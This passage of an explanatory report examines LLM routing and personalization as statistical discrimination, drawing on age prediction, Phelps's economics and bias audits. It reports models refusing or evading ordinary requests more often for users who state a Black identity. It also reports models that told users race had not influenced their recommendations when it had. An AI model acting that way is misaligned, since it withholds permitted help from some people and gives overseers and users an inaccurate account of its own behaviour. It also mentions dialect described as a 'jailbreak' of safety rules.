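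Suppressing one trait without affecting another was harder. In Mistral, suppressing gender cut the share of films associated with a gender by 17 percentage points and left the share associated with race almost unchanged. But in Qwen3-8B, suppressing race reduced the films associated with age nearly as much as those associated with race.

These results show that the cues act through the activations, but not that the model first infers who the user is. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa might get films about Black families because of the topic rather than because the model inferred their race. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations. They also note that some of the adaptation is useful, since a child should probably get films suitable for children.

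### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI acts on such a guess at scale with age prediction, which it began rolling out in January 2026. Since August, the company has automatically placed anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a restricted version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version reduces graphic content, avoids romantic language and encourages teenagers to work through their homework. The Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026), describes the version as a collection of settings, prompts and classifiers rather than a separate model.

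The system considers conversation topics, hours of activity, the age of the account, patterns of use and the user's stated age. Its estimate can change as evidence accumulates, so OpenAI may move an account out of the adult version even after it has been there for some time.

Neither OpenAI's announcements nor its help page gives an error rate. In March 2026, The Decoder and Sherwood News relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the system had classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. The Decoder says about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. The 12 percent figure predates the August launch, and the system may have improved since.

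Mistaking adults for minors also matters, because most users are adults. Suppose ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, 100 million of them minors, and the system catches 88 percent of the minors but wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It would then flag 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so about a third of those flagged would be adults. The 5 percent is invented, but the example shows why the share of minors caught is not enough to judge the system. OpenAI's policy of choosing the safer version when unsure should catch more minors but also flag more adults.

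The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested accounts registered to adults. Over many days, none of them switched to the teenagers' version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI replied that it deliberately requires several signals rather than accepting a stated age, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Until then, users get some added protection, though less than in the teenagers' version.

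The test shows that saying "I'm 13" does not reliably trigger the switch. It is weaker evidence about how the system treats real teenagers, because the testers' hours and habits may have looked like an adult's. But the delay means that protection is weakest at the start, when the system has the least information about the user.

An outside company, Persona, checks the selfies and identity documents of adults who appeal. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI stops predicting users' ages once they have verified them. Not every account can use verification, but users can also email OpenAI to object to how it uses their data for age prediction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many wrongly flagged adults complain mainly about having to hand over more personal details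 to correct the mistake.

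## In what sense is acting on the guess statistical discrimination?

A router can't observe what a user wants, much as an employer can't observe how well an applicant will work. Both have some evidence about the individual and some about people like them. Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, worked out how an employer who disliked no group would combine the two kinds of evidence.

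Phelps starts with a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule to eat outside the hotel without first checking its restaurant. The hotel's dinner would sometimes have been better, but the rule is rational if the traveller thinks the hotel is worse at least half the time and finding out would take too much time or money. Employers follow the same kind of rule when they judge applicants by skin colour or sex because information about each one is expensive.

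### Combining the person with the group

In Phelps's model, each applicant has a true skill, which the employer cannot see, and a test score, which equals the skill plus some random noise. The best estimate of the skill is a weighted average of the person's score and the average for their group:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{score} + (1-w) \times \text{group mean}, \qquad w = \frac{\operatorname{var}(\text{skill})}{\operatorname{var}(\text{skill}) + \operatorname{var}(\text{noise})}$$

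If the test is exact, w is 1 and the group mean has no effect on the estimate. If the test is almost uninformative, w is close to 0 and everyone in the group gets roughly the same estimate. Each term has a counterpart in routing.

| Term | Hiring | Routing |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | How well the applicant would work | How much detail the user wants |
| Score | Test result | What the user's messages suggest |
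| Group mean | Average skill in the applicant's group | Average taste in the user's group |
| var(skill) | How much group members differ in skill | How much group members differ in taste |
| var(noise) | How unreliable the test is | How unreliable the cues are |

Suppose two users each write a message suggesting that they want detail at level 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. One comes from a group with an average of 3 and the other from a group with an average of 7. If the variance of the noise in a single message is four times the variance of tastes, w is 0.2, and the estimates are 4.0 and 7.2. After each user has written 16 such messages with independent noise, w is 0.8 and the estimates are 7.0 and 7.8. The gap between the estimates shrinks from 3.2 to 0.8, and the two users have given the same evidence throughout.

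The group doesn't have to be demographic. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, also count groups that people choose to belong to, such as those defined by language. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, question whether a person's own characteristics can be separated from those of a group. Even a test score is informative only to an employer who knows how other people with that score have performed. Likewise, a router with no information about race or sex still treats each user as a typical sender of messages like theirs.

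The router that Fradkin and colleagues simulated works as Phelps's employer would if everyone belonged to one group. It starts with the population's average tastes as its estimate for each user and updates that estimate as the user makes choices. When the router could select from finished answers, ten user choices closed 29 percent of the gap between using only the average and using the user's exact tastes, and 40 choices closed 58 percent.

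Groups can also differ in how reliable their signals are. Phelps mentions this case briefly, and Aigner and Cain develop it, citing evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white students. An employer gives a noisier signal less weight, which pulls the estimates closer to the group mean. On average, the employer then underestimates the group's most able members and overestimates its least able ones. A router might make the same errors about people who write in a second language if it learned its cues mostly from native speakers. Suppose both groups average 5 for detail, but w is 0.8 for native speakers and 0.2 for second-language writers. Among people whose true wish for detail is 9, the average estimate would be 8.2 for native speakers and 5.8 for second-language writers.

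Aigner and Cain do not regard this alone as economic discrimination. The errors cancel out within each group, so two groups with the same average productivity still get the same average pay. They consider misjudging individuals unavoidable when information is imperfect. A router could meet a similar standard by satisfying two groups equally on average, while still misjudging people with unusual tastes in each group.

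### Who gains when a router uses the group

Suppose 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B want detailed answers, and everyone else wants plain ones. The groups are the same size. A cue, such as a technical term, appears in 60 percent of messages from people who want detail and in 30 percent of messages from people who want plain answers. The router must choose between a detailed and a plain model after one message, and both kinds of error are equally bad.

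A router that ignores the group starts from the overall share of users who want detail, 55 percent. The cue raises this to 71 percent and its absence lowers it to 41 percent, so the router sends users with the cue to the detailed model and the rest to the plain one. Phelps notes that the Boston Symphony Orchestra auditioned players behind a screen, which similarly withheld group information from the judges.

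A router that uses the group makes the same choices for B. But in A, the probability that the user wants detail is 82 percent with the cue and still 57 percent without it. The router therefore sends everyone in A to the detailed model, whatever they write.

| Users | Share of all users | Misrouted if the router ignores the group | Misrouted if it uses the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, want detail | 35% | 40% | 0% |
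| A, want plain answers | 15% | 30% | 100% |
| B, want detail | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B, want plain answers | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Everyone | 100% | 35.5% | 32% |

Using the group reduces misrouting by 3.5 percentage points, but only people in A who want detail benefit. People in A who want plain answers are worse off, since the router now misroutes all of them. This happens even though the estimates are correct and nobody in the example dislikes anyone. Phelps ends his paper by observing that discrimination "is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

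More messages would help some of the people in A who want plain answers. If cues in separate messages are independent, two messages in a row without the cue lower the probability that someone in A wants detail to 43 percent, so the router switches to the plain model. Of the people in A who want plain answers, 49 percent would send two such messages, and the other 51 percent would still get the wrong model.

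### When to leave a user with the default model

The example forces the router to pick one of two typed models, but a provider can also leave a user with the default model. Let p be the probability that a user is of a certain type. Compared with the default, the model for that type brings a gain if the guess is right and a loss if it is wrong. The expected change is

$$p \times \text{gain} - (1-p) \times \text{loss}$$

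This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{\text{loss}}{\text{gain} + \text{loss}}$$

If the gain from a match and the loss from a mismatch are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, which is the rule Phelps's traveller follows. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold is 67 percent. Fradkin and colleagues use a more general version of the rule, in which a platform changes the model or its instructions only if doing so raises the user's expected utility. For a request to be brief, they weigh the value of brevity against the risk of leaving out an important detail.

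Suppose the gain in the two-group example is 1 and the loss is 2. A router with a threshold of 67 percent sends people in A who use the cue to the detailed model and people in B who don't use it to the plain model. Everyone else keeps the default. The table shows the average change for each kind of user, compared with giving everyone the default.

| Users | Always pick the likelier type | Use the default below 67% |
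|---|---|---|
| A, want detail | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| A, want plain answers | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| B, want detail | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| B, want plain answers | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Everyone | +0.04 | +0.17 |

The threshold quadruples the average gain and greatly reduces the harm to people in A who want plain answers. But people in B who want detail do worse than before, because the cue no longer gets them the detailed model. In both groups, people with the less common taste would be better off without a router. For each signal, the rule maximizes the average gain over everyone who sends it, which can still leave a whole class of users worse off.

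A threshold can also disadvantage a group whose skill is harder to measure. Aigner and Cain describe an employer who hires only applicants whose estimated skill is above average. In their extreme case, the test is perfect for white applicants and useless for Black applicants, although both groups are equally skilled. Half of the white applicants qualify, but no Black applicants do, because they all get the average estimate.

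Using a default model when the router is unsure can also lead to different treatment for groups with the same preferences. Suppose half of each group wants detail. In the first group, the cue appears in 80 percent of messages from people who want detail and 20 percent of messages from everyone else. In the second, the figures are 60 and 40 percent. The router's guesses are then 80 percent likely to be right for the first group and 60 percent likely for the second. If the threshold for assigning a typed model is 67 percent, everyone in the first group gets one and everyone in the second keeps the default. The second group avoids mismatches but gets none of the benefit of typed models.

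### How average scores make the threshold too low

To set the threshold, a provider has to know how much a mismatch harms the user. The obvious way to find out is to test each model on the users it was meant for and on others. In the Arena simulations, steering produced an average gain of 1.1 and an average loss of 0.01. These figures put the threshold at about 1 percent, so almost any guess would justify acting. The same calculation gives 9 percent for the models that Zhao and colleagues fitted to demographic groups with DPO.

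Both thresholds are too low for a router that chooses between opposite types. The 0.01 loss is an average over users with similar tastes as well as opposite ones. If half of them gained 0.50 and the other half lost 0.52, the average would be the same. The users this router misroutes are more like the second half. A loss of 0.52 gives a threshold of 32 percent. If people with the opposite taste lose as much as the intended user gains, the threshold is 50 percent. The provider therefore needs to measure the loss among people of the other type, not among everyone the model wasn't intended for.

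An average over questions can mislead in the same way. For most questions, a short answer does little harm to someone who likes detail. For the dialect writer with chest tightness, a correct guess saves half a minute of reading, while a wrong one could leave out the signs that mean they should call an ambulance. If the loss is 20 times the gain, the router should choose the short answer only when the guess is more than 95 percent likely to be correct. A provider that uses one threshold for all questions will set it too high for recipes or too low for chest pain.

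### How routing differs from hiring

In hiring, all the applicants want the job, so an employer who underestimates one applicant gives another something the first wanted. Typed models may differ in kind but not in quality. A person who wants plain answers loses nothing when someone else gets detailed ones, and the provider can give either model to any number of people.

Economists call a difference vertical if everyone agrees which version is better and horizontal if people disagree. In the preference model that Fradkin and colleagues estimated from Arena votes, tables and emoji are horizontal, since many users like them and many do not. Accuracy is vertical by assumption, since no user in the model can prefer the less accurate of two otherwise identical answers. One way to tell the two kinds of difference apart is to ask whether people would swap versions with each other. CCC's *Algorithmic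 and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a workshop report by computer scientists and economists, mentions a similar standard, that no group should prefer another group's prediction rule to its own.

The two also differ in whose interests they serve. An employer estimates skill to make a profit, and loses money by overestimating it. A router is supposed to estimate the user's taste for the user's benefit, like a bookseller recommending a novel to a stranger. If the guess is wrong, the user is worse off, but the provider loses money only if the user complains or leaves. A user who doesn't know that another model exists has little reason to do either.

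Phelps's argument also depends on information being hard to get. An employer may need months to find out how well somebody works, but a provider can ask "short or detailed?" and get an answer in a second. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) notes that newer economic models treat the way an employer learns about people as a choice. This challenges some readers' view that Phelps showed statistical discrimination to be efficient and therefore not worth fighting. A provider that guesses when it could easily ask has likewise chosen to have poor information.

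When the models differ in kind but none is better for everybody, routing is statistical discrimination in its method, because it judges people by what is typical of others who send the same signals. But it does not ration a good that everyone wants, and the harm comes from matching people with models that don't suit them. That changes if one model is better for everybody, if the provider ranks users by cost or revenue, or if the provider's beliefs about groups are wrong.

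### When one model is better or cheaper

Models that a provider intended to differ in style may also differ in quality. The models that Zhao and colleagues fitted to Republicans abandoned correct answers under pressure somewhat more often than those fitted to Democrats, and presumably neither group wants a model that does this. The dialect writer may like short answers but still want to be told when to call an ambulance. If the model for people who like brevity leaves out such warnings, it is worse for everyone who gets it, including those whose type the router guessed correctly.

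A router that learns from users' choices could even give some people lower-quality answers by design. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16 percent of users give no weight to accuracy when they vote, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. A router that maximized predicted votes would ignore accuracy when choosing a model for the 16 percent. But some of them may not notice errors, and a person who can't tell that a dose is wrong needs the accurate model at least as much as anyone else. Some of the apparent indifference may also come from mistakes by the language model that scored accuracy.

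Cost can make the provider's interest differ from the user's. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyzes a provider that has a cheap standard model and a more expensive reasoning model. The user wants the task finished with little waiting, while the provider minimizes its own total cost. If a model fails, the user can try again or give up, and giving up may cost the provider future revenue.

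If both models are worth the wait, the user keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. The provider then prefers the model with the lower cost per success, while the user prefers the one with the shorter wait per success. Suppose the standard model takes 10 seconds, costs 1 cent and succeeds one time in four, while the reasoning model takes 20 seconds, costs 4 cents and succeeds four times in five.

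| Model | Provider's average cost per success | User's average wait per success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 cents | 40 seconds |
| Reasoning | 5 cents | 25 seconds |

When the provider chooses the standard model, it saves a cent and the user waits 15 seconds longer. Mahmood also finds that if users are unlikely to cancel, a provider can have an incentive to slow down its models so that people give up on expensive tasks.

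Mahmood's model has only one user and therefore no types. A provider with many users could also predict who will put up with retries and who will cancel, and reserve the better model for those likely to leave. Fradkin and colleagues expect that platforms funded by advertising will weigh the cost of running models against engagement and advertising revenue. Like the employer in Phelps's model, a router built for that purpose would estimate what each person is worth to the firm and offer less to those from groups with a low average.

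### When beliefs about the group are wrong

Phelps's formula gives the best estimate only if the group mean and the weight are correct. Aigner and Cain doubted that employers would stay wrong for long. An employer who overrates one group pays its members too much, so competitors with more accurate beliefs should take business from that employer. They add that competition doesn't correct a mistake that all employers make. Providers could easily share a mistake if they train on similar data, and competition is also weaker when users can't see that they got the wrong model. A belief can even become accurate because people act on it, as in the hiring models of Kenneth Arrow and of Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury.

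Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) use the term "inaccurate statistical discrimination", also the title of their paper, for unequal treatment that comes from false beliefs about groups. These beliefs may come from stereotypes or a lack of information. For example, an employer may be right about two groups in general but not realize that only the most able members of one of them apply. False beliefs can persist when decisions bring little feedback.

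They tested this with an online hiring experiment. Workers answered a set of questions. Employers then saw 20 profiles, which gave details such as country, gender, age and favourite films but not how well the worker had done, and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. They offered Americans less than Indians and women less than men. In fact, Americans and Indians had done equally well, while women had done worse than men by more than the wage gap. A researcher who assumed that employers had accurate beliefs would conclude that they disliked both Americans and men.

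Bohren and colleagues instead asked the employers what they believed. The employers expected Americans to do much worse than Indians, and women to do only slightly worse than men. These mistaken beliefs explained most of the apparent preference for Indians. When the researchers told employers the true averages and asked them to make offers to ten more workers, the offers moved in the direction the true averages implied. Yet in ten journals between 1990 and 2018, fewer than 7 percent of the economics papers on discrimination allowed for false beliefs.

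A false belief about a group can make routing less accurate than ignoring the group would. Suppose the router in the two-group example still uses the estimate that 70 percent of A want detail, but the true share is 50 percent. It sends everyone in A to the detailed model and misroutes half of them. Using only the cue, it would misroute 35 percent. And because nobody in A gets a plain answer, the provider collects no evidence of how many would have preferred one.

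*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) gives a provider little reason to trust a language model's estimate of what a group wants on average. The study compared a model's answers with the opinions of American demographic groups in Pew surveys. Replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved the answers by less than 2 percent of their error, and not reliably towards the new group's real opinions. The results were weakest for race. The study concerns opinions, however, rather than tastes in answers.

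A system can also give a signal the wrong weight. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave 12 models information about 150 invented users and checked what the models wrote about them. Depending on the model, between 35 and 49 percent of the claims went beyond the evidence, and some of these were stereotypes. If a system saves such a guess in a user's profile as a fact, it treats a noisy signal as exact, which in Phelps's formula means setting w to 1 when it should be much lower. Later messages may then do little to correct the guess.

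An outside observer can't easily tell why a router treats two groups differently. Bohren and colleagues show that the same decisions can come from accurate beliefs, false beliefs, or a higher threshold for one group. If people who write in dialect rarely get the expensive model, the provider may have correctly found that few of them want it, may have wrongly assumed so, or may require more certainty before spending money on them. In the published version of the study, Bohren and colleagues (2025) list three ways to distinguish these explanations: varying the signals that decision-makers see, asking for their beliefs, and correcting those beliefs. A router's provider can do the equivalent by checking the estimated probabilities and thresholds for each group and comparing the probabilities with what users choose when they see both answers.

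## Which users get worse answers?

Even a router with accurate beliefs about groups and a sensible threshold will serve some users worse than others. The system predicts some people's tastes less accurately, usually because few other users share them. A model may also give some people worse answers once it has inferred who they are, by getting more facts wrong, leaving more out or refusing more often. Better data on uncommon tastes would help with the first problem but not the second.

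### Users with uncommon tastes

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reward models predict the choices of people with uncommon tastes, using two datasets of simulated users. In the first, DSP, every question has five answers in different styles, and each of 500 users always prefers one style. Sixty percent prefer the academic style and 25 percent the business style. The minority consists of three groups of 5 percent each, who prefer literary, entertaining and plain answers respectively.

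In the second dataset, PersonalLLM, ten existing reward models score every answer, and each of 100 users has tastes that come almost entirely from one of those models. The minority is the 15 percent of users whose choices the fewest other users would agree with. In both datasets, the minority is defined by taste and has no particular age, sex or ethnicity.

The table shows how often each method correctly predicted which of two answers a user preferred. Random guessing would score 50 percent. VPL, GPO and P-RLHF are existing methods that give the reward model information about the user.

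| Method | DSP, minority | DSP, majority | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 31.5% | 78.8% | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| VPL | 30.9% | 77.2% | 50.3% | 86.7% |
| GPO | 33.7% | 78.2% | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| P-RLHF | 69.7% | 78.4% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on the minority | 72.7% | 76.4% | 73.3% | 90.1% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 91.1% |

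Personalization did not reliably help the minority. VPL and GPO did about as badly as the single reward model on DSP and worse on PersonalLLM. P-RLHF, which learns a separate set of numbers for each user, did far better, but still left a gap of 19 points on PersonalLLM.

An accuracy of 31 percent is worse than guessing, which suggests the model applies the majority's taste to everyone. Suppose a model always ranks academic answers first and business answers second. Half of a minority user's comparisons set their favourite style against one of those two, and the model gets all of these wrong. The other half set two minority styles against each other, and the model gets half of these right on average. Its accuracy for the minority is therefore 25 percent.

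The training objective encourages this. It rewards the model for making all the recorded choices as probable as possible, and every choice counts equally. If everyone supplies the same number of choices, the model in effect maximizes

$$0.85 \times \text{fit to the majority} + 0.15 \times \text{fit to the minority}$$

where "fit" is the average log-probability of a group's choices. A small improvement for the majority counts as much as one 5.7 times as large for the minority. A model that knows who is choosing could in principle fit both groups. But it has only 20 choices from which to learn how a particular person differs from the rest, while thousands of other choices teach it what is common.

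One DSP question asks for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt. A simulated user with literary tastes prefers a rhyming answer to a sober one in a researcher's voice. P-RLHF scored the rhyming answer 3.8 lower than the sober one, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 2 percent chance that this user would prefer it. PAFO scored it 0.7 higher, which means a 66 percent chance.

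### Combining specialists in one model

PAFO starts from a P-RLHF reward model that is trained on everyone's choices and mostly reflects the majority. It then trains a copy of this model further on a minority group's choices to make a specialist. On DSP, this raised accuracy for the minority from 69.7 to 82.7 percent but lowered it for the majority from 78.4 to 49.4 percent.

These figures give an idea of how much misrouting can harm users when tastes really differ. If accuracy measured how much users benefit, a correct match on DSP would gain 13 points and a mismatch would lose 29. Under the threshold rule, a router should then use the specialist only when the estimated probability that the user belongs to the minority is at least 69 percent. On PersonalLLM, where a match gains 16 points and a mismatch loses 15, the threshold would be 48 percent.

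PAFO avoids the need for a router by distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of others, the teachers. For each recorded choice, the teacher is the reward model for that user's group. If the teacher gives an 88 percent chance that the user prefers the first answer, the student learns to give 88 percent too. This tells the student more than the bare choice, which doesn't show how clear the preference was. The student minimizes

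$$\alpha \times \text{error on the actual choice} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{error against the teacher's probability}$$

where α sets the balance between the two. The developer needs to know the users' groups only during training. Afterwards, the student relies on the user's ID and a few of their past choices.

Compared with P-RLHF, PAFO raised minority accuracy by almost 5 points on both datasets, and majority accuracy also rose slightly. Giving minority choices more weight raised minority accuracy nearly as much, but it lowered majority accuracy by 2 points on DSP. For the DSP minority, PAFO was 43 points more accurate than a single reward model, and 38 of those points came from P-RLHF.

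The student also kept only 37 percent of the specialist's gain for the minority on DSP and 29 percent on PersonalLLM. People with uncommon tastes would therefore do better with their own specialist, if the router could recognize them.

These results are based on predicted choices, and no real person judged an answer. The simulated users had fixed and very distinct tastes, and the model, Qwen3-4B, is small. The method may also work less well for new users, because their IDs would have no learned numbers attached.

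### Style and substance

When a reward model wrongly predicts a user's taste, the user gets answers in a style they dislike. Differences in style, which includes length, tone, vocabulary and layout, are mostly what economists call horizontal, meaning that users disagree about which version is better. Substance covers whether the answer is true, whether it includes what the user needs, and whether the model answers at all. Differences in substance are mostly vertical, meaning that users would agree on which version is better, so those who get the other one are worse off.

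An audit can distinguish differences in style from differences in substance only if it measures substance separately. This requires checking responses against known correct answers, comparing their content for completeness, and counting refusals and evasions.

An early audit by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, summarized in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), put short user biographies in front of multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B gave fewer correct answers when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or a home outside the United States. They also refused to answer these users more often and were more likely to talk down to them. The questions were identical, so the biography caused the difference. However, those models are now more than two years old, and people seldom give a chatbot their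 biography.

### Wrong answers

Later audits have varied how the user writes. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, used a rule-based program to rewrite factual questions from standard English into African American English and Indian English. After a language model checked that the versions meant the same, 279 questions remained. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference fact, so its tone could not affect the score.

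| Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus | 60.2% | 52.3% | 48.4% |

The strongest model, Claude Opus (Koul does not say which version), had the largest gaps, and both were statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B was significantly worse only on Indian English. The smallest model showed no significant gap, perhaps because it got so few questions right in any version.

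Koul also simulated a router that sends shorter questions to weaker models. Both dialects tend to drop small words, so the router sent their questions to a weaker model than the standard version more often than to a stronger one. In African American English, 68 questions went to a weaker model and 42 to a stronger one. In Indian English, 101 went to a weaker model and 34 to a stronger one. Accuracy on the questions sent to a weaker model was about the same as it would have been with the model that answered the standard version, so on this benchmark the gap came from the models, not the routing. All the questions were short, though, and a weaker model might reduce accuracy more on longer ones.

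Newer models still show the gap. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested models on about 300 reasoning problems, each written in both standard English and African American English. Every model family, including GPT-5.5, did worse on the African American English versions. Yang also tested whether the way models split text into fragments caused the gap, since unusual spellings such as "buildin'" break into more pieces. Splitting all text into single characters removed this difference in how words were split, but the accuracy gap widened in five of nine models and narrowed in the other four.

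Some gaps are smaller than Koul's. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested were slightly less accurate in a less prestigious Arabic dialect than in a more prestigious one. It compares this with earlier results for English, where less prestigious varieties lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5 percent.

These tests show that some people get more wrong answers, but they don't show that the model has guessed who those people are. It may just misread their dialect more often because its training data contained less of it. If so, removing information about identity from the activations would not help.

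Kearney and colleagues ruled out this explanation by keeping the wording of the question fixed and varying only the conversation before it. In the two models they tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, the differences did not all disadvantage the same people. Given the same symptoms, both models were more likely to recommend medical attention to most non-White groups than to White users, and less likely to recommend it to older people. Both suggested lower starting salaries to non-White users, but Llama 3 suggested higher ones to women than to men. The largest average salary gap was just over $400.

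Some questions were about facts that divide Americans politically, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. Both models leaned more towards the liberal answer with women and Hispanic users, and towards the conservative answer with Black and older users. If a question has one right answer, these differences make the model more accurate for some groups than for others. The study tested only whether answers were consistent, so it does not show which groups got worse answers.

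The study probably overstates how often a user's identity matters in ordinary use. For the medical and legal topics, the researchers chose questions on which the models were unsure, because those answers are the easiest to change. Some users may also have stated their identity in the earlier conversation.

### Vaguer answers

An answer can be true and polite but too general to be useful. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers from three models that take speech as input: LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni. They used voice cloning to produce the same questions in six English accents, each with one male and one female voice, and collected 2,880 answers. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers without knowing the speaker's accent.

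When the judge rated each answer on a scale from 1 to 5, accent made no significant difference to helpfulness. When it compared two answers directly, answers to Eastern European voices lost 192 comparisons and won 142, a result chance would rarely produce. The two answers were equally respectful in 88 percent of comparisons. When the judge picked the best and worst of six answers, the accents again did not differ significantly. But 18 human raters doing a similar task rated answers to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly lower than answers to American accents, and ranked answers to Indian English highest.

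Low-rated answers were about half as long as high-rated ones, and the judge often described them as generic. Nearly all of them came from the two weaker models, and Qwen3-Omni produced only four out of 879. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni transcribed every accent about equally well, so mishearing probably doesn't explain why their answers differed by accent. It might explain the differences for LFM2-Audio, whose transcripts were much worse for some accents than for others. Each accent had only one male and one female voice, so the effect of an accent can't be separated from that of a particular voice.

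When asked to identify the accents, the models were right 19 percent of the time, barely better than the 17 percent expected from guessing. A provider that tested for bias by asking its model where the speaker came from would therefore find almost no evidence of it.

Less fluent writing also gets weaker answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency and scored the answers of 34 open models. They rated the requests from 1 to 4 on aspects such as vocabulary, organization and spelling. Requests rated one point higher on one aspect got answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. By comparison, models ten times larger scored 0.21 points higher.

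Some of this effect may come from the requests. One aspect measured was how well a request developed its ideas, and a vague request gives any model less information. Among requests with closely matched meanings, those with clearer content, vocabulary or spelling still tended to get better answers, but those with better grammar tended to get slightly worse ones. The language model that scored the answers also agreed only moderately with human judges.

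### Refusals and tone

Haq and Saldías compared the effect of stating an identity with the effect of writing in a dialect. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user wrote in standard English and claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no biography but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

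Qwen never refused. Gemma was an estimated 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be White, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse one who claimed to be Singaporean. Since these prompts differed in only one word, the stated identity must have caused the difference. Refusals were much rarer without a biography. Gemma evaded the request 630 times when the user claimed to be Black, 116 times when the instruction was in African American English, and 95 times when it was in standard English with no biography.

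Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety rules, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 38 of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals were outright refusals. The rest avoided the task in other ways, such as requesting the full prompt. The biography may have made the request more confusing, and the dialect prompts didn't include it.

They also measured how close each completion was to the Wikipedia text and how negative it was. Completions for users who claimed to be Black or Singaporean were very slightly further from the text than those for users who claimed to be White. Dialect prompts produced more negative completions, but a negative statement can be accurate, so a negativity score alone can rate a more informative answer as worse. For example, when asked about the American politician Jesse Jackson Jr., the models wrote vaguely of "legal trouble"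 if the user stated a race, but mentioned his corruption conviction if the user wrote in dialect.

A model that answers everyone can still vary its tone. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, repeating each request under eight stated identities that combined age, gender and whether the person was born in the United States. Neither model refused anyone. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older US-born women. The effect was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard but amounted to less than one extra word per answer. Llama was less positive with older immigrant women than with younger immigrant men, a small to medium effect that was barely statistically significant.

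Amiri-Margavi and colleagues compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures for each of two models, 224 comparisons in all, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. If identity made no difference, about 11 of them would still look significant by chance. The study also can't show whether anyone got worse advice, because it measured only tone and kept the structure and approximate length of every answer the same. It used a version of GPT-4 from January 2024.

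### Recommendations that follow race

When a request has no single right answer, it is harder to tell a useful adjustment from a stereotype. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked seven models to recommend either American universities or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. They sent about 120,000 requests, in which users stated their race, mentioned something associated with it, wrote in an associated dialect, or gave no sign of it. They then used official statistics to calculate the share of students or residents in each recommended place who were of the user's race.

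Recommendations changed most when users stated their race. They changed less, but consistently, when users mentioned something associated with a race, and very little when dialect was the only cue. The models' default recommendations already resembled those for White users, so White users got similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. Users of other races had to say more about themselves to get recommendations that took their background into account.

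The researchers then asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered no to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were on average 17.1 percent Black, compared with 12.5 percent when users gave no sign of their race. All seven models showed significant differences of this kind for Black, Hispanic and Asian users, even when the models answered no. When users had only hinted at their race, the models answered yes at most 7.7 percent of the time.

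A Black user may well want to live in a neighbourhood with more Black residents, so a higher percentage doesn't make a recommendation worse. The range of options and the reasons the models gave show poor service more clearly. When users said they were Black, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended contained only 7.8 percent of the three cities' Black residents, compared with more than half for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Although all users raised the same worries about cost, answers put more emphasis on part-time work when users wrote in a dialect associated with Black people, and on lenient admissions when they wrote in one associated with Hispanic people. All seven models date from 2024, so the exact figures may no longer apply.

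### Do users want answers in their own register?

A provider could defend some of these differences by arguing that people routinely adjust their speech to each other. Someone who writes in dialect or simple English may want an answer in the same variety of language and at the same level of formality, in which case varying the answers by writer would serve users well.

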